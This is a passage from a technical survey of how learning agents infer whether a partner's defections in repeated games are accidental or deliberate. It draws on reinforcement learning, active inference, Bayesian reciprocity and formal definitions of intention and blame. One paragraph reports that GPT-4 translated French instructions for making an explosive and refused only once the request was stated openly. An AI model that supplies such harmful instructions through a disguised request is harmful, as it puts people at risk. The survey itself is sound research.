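The agent keeps a running total of the shortfalls, with a minimum of zero, and switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps when the total passes a limit. This total measures the agent's loss, so unlike the original debit, it also rises if the partner harms the agent without gaining anything.

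With the switching rule, the agent and the selfish learner averaged a combined 5.99 of a possible 6 points in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. The rule worked even when both agents were learning at the same time.

The rule treats a slip as a choice, but it can unintentionally allow for some slips. The size of this allowance depends on how random the agent's own cooperative policy is, not on how often its partner slips, because the agent uses that policy to predict what a cooperative partner would do. If the policy cooperates 95 per cent of the time, the agent expects 2.85 immediate points from a round in which it cooperates. A defection then adds 2.85 to the total and each act of cooperation subtracts 0.15, so 19 cooperative rounds cancel one defection. If the policy always cooperates, nothing cancels a defection, and even rare slips eventually lead to punishment.

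The agent learns a model of its partner that could help it recognise slips. The model gives a probability for each of the partner's possible actions, and a defection is more likely to be an accident if the model had given cooperation a high probability. But Morri and colleagues use these predictions only to choose the agent's actions, not in the switching rule.

Switching was less useful in a small version of Cleanup, where an agent can "zap" another to put it out of play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training when paired with a selfish learner, compared with 11,000 by cooperative agents paired with each other. The pair's total reward averaged 16, compared with 18 when the agent always cooperated and 14 for two selfish learners. The results varied too much between runs for these differences to be reliable, but Morri and colleagues suggest that the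 main difficulty in this game is coordination, not exploitation. A partner that neglects the river may not have learned that cleaning it makes apples grow, and zapping that partner stops it from cleaning while it is out of play.

### Training without a switching rule

Some recent agents have no explicit rule for deciding when to retaliate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy in three social dilemmas. They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps a running balance, only during training, of how the model has done compared with what was expected. If it has recently done better than expected, training favours actions that help its partner, and if it has done worse, training favours actions that hurt the partner.

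Piche and colleagues estimate what to expect by comparing several games that share the same random events, such as the values of the items that the players divide. This luck affects all the games equally, so the comparison keeps it from being attributed to the partner during training. The same comparison could largely remove the effect of slips if they occurred in the same rounds of every game. After training, however, the model sees only one game at a time and cannot use the comparison to recognise a slip.

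In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to work out their partner's strategy from the history of play. They played half their training games with other learning agents and half with simple partners that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities after each possible result. The learning agents came to cooperate with one another, but they ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the simple partners or told the agents who they were facing.

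Some of the simple partners cooperate most of the time but defect in, say, one round in ten. An agent that sees only the moves cannot tell such a partner from one that always means to cooperate but defects by mistake at that rate. Training can therefore teach an agent to respond to occasional defections in ways that increase its reward without teaching it that some are accidents. It would respond the same way to a partner that defected deliberately at that rate.

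## Inferring a hidden intention from a noisy action

An agent that records only the actions that took effect in each round can't represent what its partner intended. If Ana records a round as "Ana cooperated, Ben defected", she may learn that Ben often cooperates after such rounds, but she can't represent that he meant to cooperate.

Mahadew and Shock built an agent that can form this thought and compared it with one that can't.

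### Keeping intentions and actions apart

The new agent uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the state is hidden and the agent sees only evidence of it. Here the hidden state is the pair of actions the two players intended, and the evidence is the pair that took effect. The agent knows its own intention, so it is uncertain only about its partner's.

An observation model gives the probability of seeing each action given the players' intentions. At 10 per cent noise, if both players meant to cooperate, the agent will see mutual cooperation with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, only one particular player defecting with a probability of 0.09, and both defecting with a probability of 0.01. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' theorem to combine these probabilities with how likely it thought each intention was beforehand.

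The agent has to learn the other half of the model, which describes how the partner's next intention depends on the previous round. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible change, so it treats them all as equally likely, and then adds what it infers from play. After a long period of cooperation, it might estimate a 95 per cent chance that its partner will intend to cooperate again. The Derived Belief Strategy learned similar rules, but it either ignored an exception or gave up the rule, while this agent assigns each exception a probability.

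The model is limited by its simplifying assumption that the partner's next intention depends on what both players meant to do, because a real partner reacts to what they actually did. Suppose Ana means to cooperate but defects by mistake, and Ben, who plays tit-for-tat, retaliates. Ana can see her own mistake, but her model cannot connect Ben's defection with it, so it records that he chose to defect after both had meant to cooperate. A contrite player would know that the mistake had provoked him.

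### What makes the agent cooperate

Mahadew and Shock's agent chooses its actions by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience. It judges each plan by its expected payoff and by how much it should reveal about the partner's current intention and about how the partner responds to different situations. The rival agent, which follows Demekas, Heins and Klein's *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), uses the same method but treats the actions that took effect as the true state.

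Against tit-for-tat at 10 per cent noise, the hidden-intention agent explored briefly, between about rounds 15 and 25, when it expected to learn much more about its partner by cooperating than by defecting. Its probability of cooperating rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. The rival agent moved towards cooperation much more slowly because noise kept making its partner seem unpredictable and the agent never finished exploring.

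With the two information terms, the hidden-intention agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in 70 per cent of rounds at 10 per cent noise. When Mahadew and Shock removed the terms, neither agent exceeded 20 per cent once there was noise, and the hidden-intention agent did slightly worse than its rival. Representing intentions is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. The agent also needs a reason to keep cooperating until it discovers that its partner will reciprocate.

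The agent also needs to plan ahead. Against tit-for-tat without noise, a version that planned only one round ahead earned 1.04 points a round, hardly more than the 1 point for mutual defection, while a version that planned three rounds ahead earned about 2.96. An agent that knows exactly what its partner intends can still defect if it does not look far enough ahead to see the retaliation.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* by separating an agent's ability to predict its partner from its concern for the partner's payoff. Their agents gave a weight λ to the partner's payoff and 1 − λ to their own. Agents that gave the partner's payoff no weight mostly defected, even when they inferred the partner's habits from its play. Cooperation was sustained when both agents gave the other's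 payoff a large weight, and inference helped only modestly, near the point where cooperation began. Planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with tit-for-tat.

Concern for the partner can also leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent that looks one round ahead does better by its own standard if it cooperates whenever λ, the weight it gives the partner's payoff, is above (1 + x)/5, where x is the chance that the partner cooperates. This threshold is 0.4 with a certain cooperator but only 0.2 with a certain defector, who gains more from the agent's cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues found that the more caring of two unequal agents was open to systematic exploitation.

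### How many defections count as noise

To work out when their agent should forgive, Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for what it sees over h rounds. Either the partner meant to cooperate in all of them, which has a prior probability of pʰ, or it meant to defect in all of them, which gets the remaining 1 − pʰ. Here p is the learned chance that the partner means to cooperate after a round in which both did. The agent attributes the defections to noise as long as the first explanation is more probable. The largest number it can forgive is

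k* = ½ × [h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down

For h = 5, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.954, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The chance that the partner means to cooperate five times in a row is 0.954⁵ = 0.790.
2. The odds are 0.790/0.210 = 3.77, with a logarithm of 1.33.
3. The noise term is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94.
4. The limit is ½ × (5 + 1.33/2.94) = 2.73, which rounds down to 2.

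The cooperative explanation is about 70 times as likely as the other if there are two defections in five rounds, but only a fifth as likely if there are three.

This rule is weak because it considers only partners whose intentions are entirely good or entirely bad over the five rounds. Mahadew and Shock also examine partners with mixed intentions and report that the limit stays the same at this noise level, but their comparison lists the original limit as 1, whereas their formula gives 2. If the partner decides independently each round, with a 0.954 probability of meaning to cooperate, the chance that it meant to cooperate in all five rounds is 52 per cent after one defection and 27 per cent after two. The more realistic test therefore allows one defection in five rounds.

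### When both players infer intentions

Two hidden-intention agents cooperate well when slips are rare. At 5 per cent noise, they both cooperated in 80 per cent of rounds, while players who always meant to cooperate would have done so in 90 per cent. At 10 per cent noise, their rate of mutual cooperation was 60 per cent, close to the rival agent's. At 15 per cent noise, it fell to 25 per cent, and they earned less than their rivals, whose cooperation declined gradually.

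The agents had not become worse at recognising slips. The limit for five rounds was 2 at all three noise levels, and even at 15 per cent noise a well-meaning partner would stay within it 97 per cent of the time. The trouble is that accurate inference can turn a single misjudgement into a lasting conflict:

1. A few slips close together convince Ana that Ben probably means to defect, so she chooses to defect.
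2. Ben correctly infers that she meant it, and retaliates.
3. Ana correctly infers that he meant it too. At 5 per cent noise, an agent that has just defected against a cooperator expects its partner to mean cooperation only 45 per cent of the time. If the partner then defects, the agent sees a 4 per cent chance of a slip, compared with 52 per cent after mutual cooperation.
4. Both add these rounds to their records and expect less cooperation in future, so the next slip is more likely to look deliberate.

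Each agent correctly infers what the other intends to do, but neither represents why the other changed. An agent therefore can't tell whether its partner mistook an accidental action for a deliberate one or has begun to exploit the agent.

Tit-for-tat cannot take part in such a spiral, because it has no beliefs to change. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) point out more generally, in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, that a Bayesian player's beliefs can settle on the truth if its partner follows a fixed strategy, but a partner that is also Bayesian has no fixed strategy to find.

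Mahadew and Shock predict that cooperation will break down when a partner is more likely than not to mean at least one defection in the planning window. For a five-round window, this happens when p, the probability that the partner means to cooperate in a given round, falls below 0.87. The agents' estimates of p were 0.954, 0.907 and 0.761 at the three noise levels, which fits the prediction. However, Mahadew and Shock took these estimates from round 500 of the same games, so the low value at 15 per cent noise could be a result of the collapse as much as its cause.

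The collapse also depends on how often the agents update their models of their partners. In trials at 5 per cent noise, agents that updated every five rounds achieved mutual cooperation only 16 per cent of the time. Those that waited 50 rounds achieved it 82 per cent of the time, because a few unlucky rounds had less influence on their estimates.

Starting beliefs matter even more. The table shows average points per round for pairs of identical players, with two simpler rules for comparison.

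| Both players | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer intentions, starting neutral | 2.84 | 2.69 | 2.11 |
| Infer intentions, expecting reciprocity | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| Infer intentions, expecting defection | 2.92 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one third) | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| Always mean to cooperate | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.83 |

The first three rows are Mahadew and Shock's results. The fourth uses a standard formula that appears in Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), *Inferring to C or not to C*. If two players each cooperate with probability p after a cooperation and q after a defection, their long-run rate of cooperation is q/(1 − p + q). At 15 per cent noise, p is 0.85 and q is about 0.38, which gives a rate of 0.72 and an average of 2.64 points.

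Generous tit-for-tat does slightly better than neutral inferrers at low noise and much better at 15 per cent noise, although it doesn't infer why its partner defected. Inferrers that start out expecting reciprocity do better still, and come within 0.04 points of the best possible cooperative result. But when both agents start with that expectation, it could account for most of their success. Mahadew and Shock tested these starting beliefs only in self-play, which cannot show whether the agents would stop cooperating with an exploiter.

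Learning agents can also come to forgive a fixed share of defections without modelling intentions. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners. Each adjusted its own probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation (p) and after a partner's defection (q) in the direction that most increased its payoff. At first, they all stopped forgiving defections. If they all learned at the same rate, they went on to defect permanently. If their learning rates varied, the slow learners kept rewarding cooperation long enough for the whole population to move to generous tit-for-tat, forgiving about half of all defections.

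### Results against other partners

Mahadew and Shock report that, against tit-for-tat, their agent has a consistent advantage over its rival at every noise level up to 20 per cent, but this advantage is barely visible in the scores from their search for the best settings. The table gives average points per round for the settings they selected.

| Noise | Self-play: hidden intentions | Self-play: rival | Against tit-for-tat: hidden intentions | Against tit-for-tat: rival |
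|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 10% | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 15% | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.25 |

The main experiment could have detected a smaller difference than the search, because it used 30 games of 5,000 rounds for each setting, while the search used five games of 1,000 rounds. But Mahadew and Shock's explanation is that their agent commits to cooperation sooner, and an early start should matter more in short games. At 10 per cent noise, the agent achieved mutual cooperation in 63 per cent of rounds, compared with 57 per cent for its rival, but didn't earn more.

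A tie is the expected result against this partner. If an agent always intends to cooperate with tit-for-tat, half of the defections it sees will be the partner's slips and half will be retaliation for its own slips, whatever the noise level. At the noise levels in the table, cooperating is the best reply to both. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last action whether or not its own last defection was a slip, so the agent has to learn that cooperation is the better choice but gains nothing by working out which defections were deliberate.

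The clearest advantage is therefore in self-play at 5 and 10 per cent noise, and some of it may come from extra information, because Mahadew and Shock gave their agent, but not the rival, the exact noise level. They argue that the rival could not have used this knowledge properly without a way to represent intentions, but acknowledge that a rival whose starting beliefs reflect the noise recovers much of the advantage. They leave a fuller comparison with a noise-aware rival to future work.

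The noise level may not be hard to estimate. An agent can see when its own actions misfire, so if both players' actions misfire equally often, it can use its own error rate as the estimate. At 10 per cent noise, 100 rounds would give a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Against the Pavlov strategy, also known as win-stay lose-shift, both agents learned to exploit their partner. Because Pavlov switches after every bad result, a player who always defects against it alternates between 5 points and 1 point, averaging 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With 5 per cent noise, always defecting against Pavlov earns more than playing Pavlov against it, about 2.93 points a round compared with 2.78. The hidden-intention agent was slower to start exploiting Pavlov because it expected cooperation for longer, and it scored slightly less than the other agent.

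Mahadew and Shock also tested the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters get 4 points each if both choose stag and 2 each if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. The two agents scored about the same in this game. Each still had to predict whether its partner would hunt stag, but a player can't gain by choosing hare against a stag hunter, so neither agent had to distinguish exploitation from a slip.

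### Defections disguised as accidents

A partner who defects rarely enough to look accidental, the kind of hypocrite that worried Au and Nau, can exploit an agent that forgives probable slips. If the agent forgives every defection within the limit of two in five rounds, a partner who deliberately defects that often averages 3.8 points a round and leaves the agent 1.8, ignoring noise. The agent would earn 3.4 by always defecting against the same partner. In their 2023 simulations, Patra and colleagues found that players who were more generous than their inferences suggested were easy to exploit when cooperation brought only a modest benefit and the future counted for less.

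Mahadew and Shock did not test their agent against such a partner. The agent should learn to expect fewer cooperative intentions from it, but their rule for counting slips might not help. At 5 per cent noise, an agent using the rule still forgives two defections in five rounds when p has fallen to 0.6, because the rule compares slips only with an intention to defect in all five rounds. Yet if the partner decides afresh each round, only about 7 per cent of its defections are slips.

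An agent can infer whether a partner is defecting deliberately by keeping a running count of defections, as Hutter's version of tit-for-tat does. At 10 per cent noise, a partner who deliberately defects in two rounds out of five will appear to defect about 42 times in 100 rounds, 36 times on purpose and 6 times by accident. A partner who always intends to cooperate will appear to defect about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3. The difference usually becomes clear within 25 rounds. The count shows that most of the first partner's defections must have been deliberate, though not which ones.

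Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, worked out how such a count should be used by a tax authority that cannot tell evasion from an honest oversight. The authority should punish an offence only if the taxpayer's rate of past offences exceeds the accident rate by more than a certain margin, and this margin should shrink slowly. After t rounds, it is

margin = √(2c × ε(1 − ε) × ln(ln t) / t)

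where c is any number above 1. The table shows the result for 10 per cent noise and c = 1.1. The last column allows for the fact that some deliberate defections also misfire.

| Rounds | Expected slips | Defections allowed | Room for deliberate defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | about 7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 119 | about 24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,066 | about 83 |

As the margin shrinks, the number of deliberate defections that can go unpunished keeps growing, but their share of all rounds falls from about 7 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A partner could profit indefinitely from a fixed margin by staying just below the limit, but without any margin the authority would keep punishing honest people whenever chance took their record above the average. Rubinstein proved that under the shrinking margin the authority punishes an honest person only a finite number of times, and nobody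 can raise their long-run average by offending deliberately.

A long-run average ignores temporary gains. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) studied an employer who sees an employee's results but not their effort, when both care more about the near future. The employer reviews the results at intervals, imposes a penalty period if they are too poor, and then starts a new record. Reliable evidence takes time to collect, so the threat of a penalty has less effect on an employee who cares little about later rewards. An employee with very good early results can also "coast" until the next review.

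Starting a new record at each review limits how much credit a partner can save up, but it also gives the partner a new allowance of defections. Suppose an agent reviews its partner every 100 rounds at 10 per cent noise and tolerates up to 15 defections. An honest partner will fail about 4 per cent of reviews by chance. A partner who keeps track of its accidental defections can add about five deliberate ones per review, gaining about 10 points while the agent loses about 15. The partner who defected in two rounds out of five gained 80 points over 100 rounds, while the agent lost 120.

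*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a partner's record when punishment is permanent. The players agree to choose actions at random in fixed proportions and see only the resulting actions, which poses the same statistical problem as a known rate of slips. One test runs continuously and keeps the chance of punishing an honest partner below a chosen level, however long the game lasts. But its guarantee against deviation covers only partners who deviate at a steady rate, not one who behaves well for a long time and then changes.

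The other test examines separate batches of rounds and can deter any pattern of deviation, but each batch adds another chance of a false alarm. An honest partner with a 1 per cent chance of failing each batch has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least one in 100, and a single failure ends cooperation permanently. Capitaine and colleagues conclude that players must choose between protecting honest partners and deterring every kind of cheating.

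Even in simpler cases, a strategy with a very short memory cannot both forgive errors and protect itself from exploitation. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) proves that, in games among several players, a strategy must remember more than k rounds to recover from up to k errors and prevent others from repeatedly exploiting it.

Brief relationships leave much more room for exploitation. In a ten-round game at 10 per cent noise, an honest partner will defect twice or more about 26 per cent of the time, so a partner who defects twice on purpose is hard to distinguish from an honest one. A partner who can leave and return under a new name can repeat this indefinitely. Simple counts also treat all defections alike, so when some rounds matter more than others, a partner can save its deliberate defections for the rounds where it gains most.

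To infer intent from how often a partner defects, an agent must know how often honest partners defect by mistake. A partner who defects in 18 per cent of rounds may always intend to cooperate but have 18 per cent of its actions flipped by noise, or it may intend to defect in one round in ten and have 10 per cent of its actions flipped. If the agent estimates the noise from the partner's own record, it will mistake an exploiter who defects at a steady rate from the first round for an error-prone cooperator. It is safer for the agent to use its own error rate, provided that the partner is no more prone to error than the agent is.

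## Inferring how much a partner values one's welfare

Counting defections works when the same game repeats, because each defection then means roughly the same thing. But Ana and Ben's dealings vary. One week Ben can save Ana an afternoon by spending ten minutes on her report, and the next week the same help would take him a day. Refusing the first favour reveals more about him than refusing the second. When games vary like this, an agent can treat intent as a lasting trait of the partner, namely how much the partner values the agent's welfare compared with its own.

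Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, express this as a weight λ. A player tries to maximise

own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

so λ is 0 for a selfish player, positive for one who wants to help and negative for one who wants to do harm. If Ben can pay 1 point to give Ana 3, he does so only if his λ is above 1/3. A refusal is compatible with mild kindness, indifference or hatred, but other games narrow the range. If he won't pay 1 point to give her 10, his λ is below 0.1. If he pays 1 point to take 3 away from her, it is below −1/3.

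Qi and Vul's simulated agents had the same difficulty in prisoner's dilemmas. They could not tell how spiteful a constant defector was, because every player with a negative λ always defects. They made much better estimates with a wider range of games.

Tit-for-tat took over the simulated population when every game was a prisoner's dilemma with changing payoffs, but when the payoffs could take any form, it did no better than choosing at random and died out first. Copying a partner's last action makes little sense if the action now has a different effect. A selfish agent that inferred λ came to dominate instead. It used the estimate to predict what its partners would do and earn more, not to decide whom to help. Inference produces conditional cooperation only if the agent's own concern for its partner depends on what it infers.

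### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent with this property. With one partner, their Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

own payoff + B × partner's payoff

where B is its belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. With several partners, it adds a term for each. It considers only the current game, so it pays a cost c to give a benefit b whenever B is above c/b. A favour that costs 1 and gives 3 requires a belief above 1/3, and one that costs 2 and gives 3 requires a belief above 2/3.

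The definition of a Reciprocator is circular, because a Reciprocator values other Reciprocators. To predict what Ana would do if she were one, Ben needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by assuming that both players see the same events and know that they do. Each player can then work out what an outside observer would believe and treat those beliefs as shared.

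Suppose Ana and Ben take turns to decide whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3, and 10 per cent of actions go wrong. Each starts with a belief of 0.5 that the other is a Reciprocator, 0.25 that the other is selfish and 0.25 that the other is an altruist, who always counts both payoffs equally. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to the action that a player of a given type would choose and 0.05 to the other action. (Only the ratio between these numbers affects the result.) Ben is a Reciprocator and means to give, but he slips and keeps his point. Ana updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem:

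| Ben's possible type | Belief before | Probability of keeping | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.095 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.048 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 | 0.857 |

Her belief that he is a Reciprocator is now below 1/3, so she keeps her point too. But Ben knows how his slip must have looked, and that a Reciprocator in her place would also have refused. Her refusal is therefore evidence only against her being an altruist, and his belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to 0.65. He gives on his next turn. This returns her belief about him to exactly 0.5, so she gives as well. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would have kept refusing until another slip. Mahadew and Shock's agents could not have restored cooperation this way, because they could infer that a partner meant to defect but not why.

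Once Ana has given, Ben's belief in her is 0.95. If she later refuses by accident, his belief falls only to 0.65, and he goes on giving. The agent forgives less at the start than once it trusts its partner, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare to the importance of first impressions.

The agent is less generous to altruists. If Ana had given after Ben refused, his belief that she was an altruist would have risen to 0.86, and he would have stopped giving to her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those who share its rule, which excludes people who forgive everything.

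### Results in simulated populations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in populations where players tended to copy the types that earned more. In each game of their main test, a player could do nothing or help others in various ways, with costs and benefits drawn at random so that no two games were alike. Selfish players were the most common type when pairs met fewer than three times, and Reciprocators were the most common in longer relationships. With nine games per pair, Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players at error rates below 30 per cent. They also did better than an agent that tried to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's.

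Reciprocators could also learn by watching other players' games. When players met only once but everyone could observe everyone else, cooperation survived execution noise of more than 20 per cent. Misperception was more damaging, and selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5 per cent of actions. The model assumes that any two players hold the same beliefs, although players who have seen different things form different ones.

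In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators competed with fixed strategies including tit-for-tat, its generous version, Pavlov, extortion strategies and Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates again. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down at error rates above about 10 per cent. Reciprocators remained the most common type at two to three times that rate, and also when cooperation brought smaller benefits.

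The Reciprocator had an advantage over its rivals because its starting beliefs included every type of player in the tournament. It only had to work out which type it was facing. None of the rivals learned about their partners the way the Derived Belief Strategy does.

A partner who is not on the list can exploit this, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. If Ana alternates between giving and keeping in the game above, starting with giving, each refusal exactly cancels the favour before it. Ben's belief that she is a Reciprocator moves between 0.65 and 0.5 and never falls below 1/3, so he gives every time. Over two turns each, Ana gains 5 points and Ben gains 1, whereas each would gain 4 if Ana also gave every time. Someone who refuses half the time is a poor match for all three types, but the agent only considers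 how well each type fits relative to the others. Adding a fourth type for such partners would solve this case but not the general problem.

### Comparison with human play

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their agent with people only in general terms, but other work provides evidence that people reason about their partners in a similar way. Khalvati and colleagues (2019) studied 29 adults playing a game in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common fund. A model of players who reason about the rest of the group fitted their choices significantly better than a model of reinforcement learning from rewards alone. This supports the idea that people infer what others are like, but not the more specific claim that they value others in proportion to similarity.

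In the ultimatum game, a Reciprocator would accept 2 coins out of 10 from any proposer, because its weight on the proposer's payoff cannot fall below zero. Many people in Falk's experiment, however, rejected such an offer when the proposer could have split the money equally. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a negative weight could represent this kind of punishment, but leave this to future work.

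### Wanting the harm or only accepting it

A low λ covers both indifference and spite, and an agent may need to respond to them differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, separate them by asking whether a person would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the harm. Their full definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes for which

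value of the action ≤ value of the best alternative, if those outcomes stayed as the action would have made them

The person intended to affect the outcomes in that set.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a tree with six apples. Ben could take three and leave Ana three, but he takes all six. The table shows what each choice is worth to him if he is indifferent to Ana (λ = 0) and if he is spiteful (λ = −½).

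| Ben's choice | Indifferent | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Takes six | 6 | 6 |
| Takes three | 3 | 1.5 |
| Takes three, but Ana gets none anyway | 3 | 3 |
| Takes three, but he gets six anyway | 6 | 4.5 |
| Takes three, but he gets six and Ana none anyway | 6 | 6 |

If Ben is indifferent to Ana's welfare, guaranteeing him six apples removes his reason for taking them all, so he intended his own gain and Ana's loss was a side effect. If he is spiteful, only guaranteeing both his gain and Ana's loss removes that reason, so he intended both.

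The simple question would not have revealed the spite, because the spiteful Ben would have taken six apples for his own gain alone, even if Ana could not have lost by it. The definition also counts harm that is a means to something else. If Ben took the apples so that Ana would give up on the tree and leave it to him, he intended her to go without, even if he had nothing against her.

Whether Ben is indifferent or spiteful affects what will deter him. A fine of 4 apples for taking all six would deter an indifferent Ben, because he would end up with 2 apples instead of the 3 he would get from an even split. A spiteful Ben would still take all six, because he values that outcome at 2, even after the fine, and the even split at only 1.5.

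Ward and colleagues found a fault in the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which defines the intended result as the best one the agent thought possible. They imagine an algorithm that recommends addictive videos to keep someone watching. Its best result is that the viewer falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the viewer to watch only when the viewer falls asleep. Ward and colleagues require the action to have made a difference to the result, so a partner who merely benefits from an agent's bad luck did not intend that bad luck.

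### Testing for intent by changing the situation

These definitions use the partner's beliefs and preferences, which an agent usually cannot see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a version based on behaviour, in which a partner intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to a program that other researchers had trained to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. With the coin placed directly in front of it, the program still went to the far end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places did change course.

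Ana could test Ben by making sure she has apples of her own. If he stops emptying the tree, her loss was one of his reasons. If he carries on, she learns less, since the spiteful Ben in the table would carry on too. Agents seldom control their partners' circumstances, but when games vary, some games will separate a partner's gain from the agent's loss without anyone arranging it.

The test can mislead if the change also affects what the partner knows. At Ward and colleagues' request, GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues think that the model may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that the new wording changed how it balanced helpfulness against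 harm. The two definitions are equivalent only for an agent that chooses optimally in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, and a partly trained agent may do neither.

Whether someone intended an outcome can also depend on which alternative the observer has in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but he intended only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents.

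### Blame without intent

The indifferent Ben did not intend to harm Ana, but he could have avoided it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention:

blame = increase in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the smaller N is, the more the extra cost of an alternative reduces blame. If Ben's action raised the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.9 and the alternative would have cost him no more, his blame is 0.7. If the alternative would have cost him 5 more and N is 10, his blame is 0.35. These probabilities can be the ones Ben should have believed rather than the ones he did. For example, a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug is judged by what the doctor should have known.

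Individual blame is harder to assign when people share a resource. Suppose a fish stock collapses if more than two of ten people overfish. Someone who is sure that the other nine will overfish has zero blame, because holding back would not save the fish. If all ten reason this way, nobody is individually to blame, although together they could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also assessing the group as a single agent, but they leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. An agent that relied only on individual blame would have no reason to respond to anyone in such a group.

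### No learner can cooperate with every partner

The Reciprocator relies on a list of the kinds of partner it might have. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved that a learner needs some assumption of this kind about its partner, even if the partner forgives every mistake.

In their example, Ana and Ben each choose one of N actions. Ana gets 1 point if they match and 0 if they do not. Ben is forgiving in a precise sense: if Ana commits to one action for good, her long-run average will be the same whatever she did before. Yet for any learning method Ana might use, there is a forgiving Ben with whom she does worse than she would have done by choosing the best action and sticking to it. Ben can exploit one of two weaknesses:

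- If Ana eventually settles on an action, Ben acts at random until she has almost certainly done so. From then on, he would match only the action that she was least likely to settle on.
- If Ana never stops experimenting, Ben predicts how long she will try each action. He acts at random for that long and would match her afterwards, but she nearly always gives up too soon.

With ten actions, Ana averages at most about 0.2 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, when she could have averaged 1. If her method settles only sometimes, the proof guarantees a smaller loss of about 0.32 points.

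This is a worst case, since Ben needs to know Ana's method and has no evident reason to behave this way. If her method isn't guaranteed to settle, he might even need to calculate something that no computer can. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. They propose ruling out partners who behave like this by assuming that Ben adapts for a reason, given what he believes about Ana. To use that assumption, Ana would have to consider why he changes his behaviour.

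*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) described groups of learners that reliably cooperate with one another and asked whether one agent could learn to cooperate with any such partner. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, showed that the group's reliable cooperation is not enough to make this possible, because its members may use arbitrary conventions that a newcomer cannot guess. A newcomer who has watched members play together can imitate them until play is going well, then commit to a strategy that gives a rational partner no reason to switch to anything worse. This takes far fewer examples than learning to imitate them perfectly.

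However, the method does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. Loftin and colleagues call a learner rational if it does nearly as well as the best single action would have done against its partner's actual moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best single action is always defection, so two learners that defect against each other both count as rational.

### Good faith under another standard of fairness

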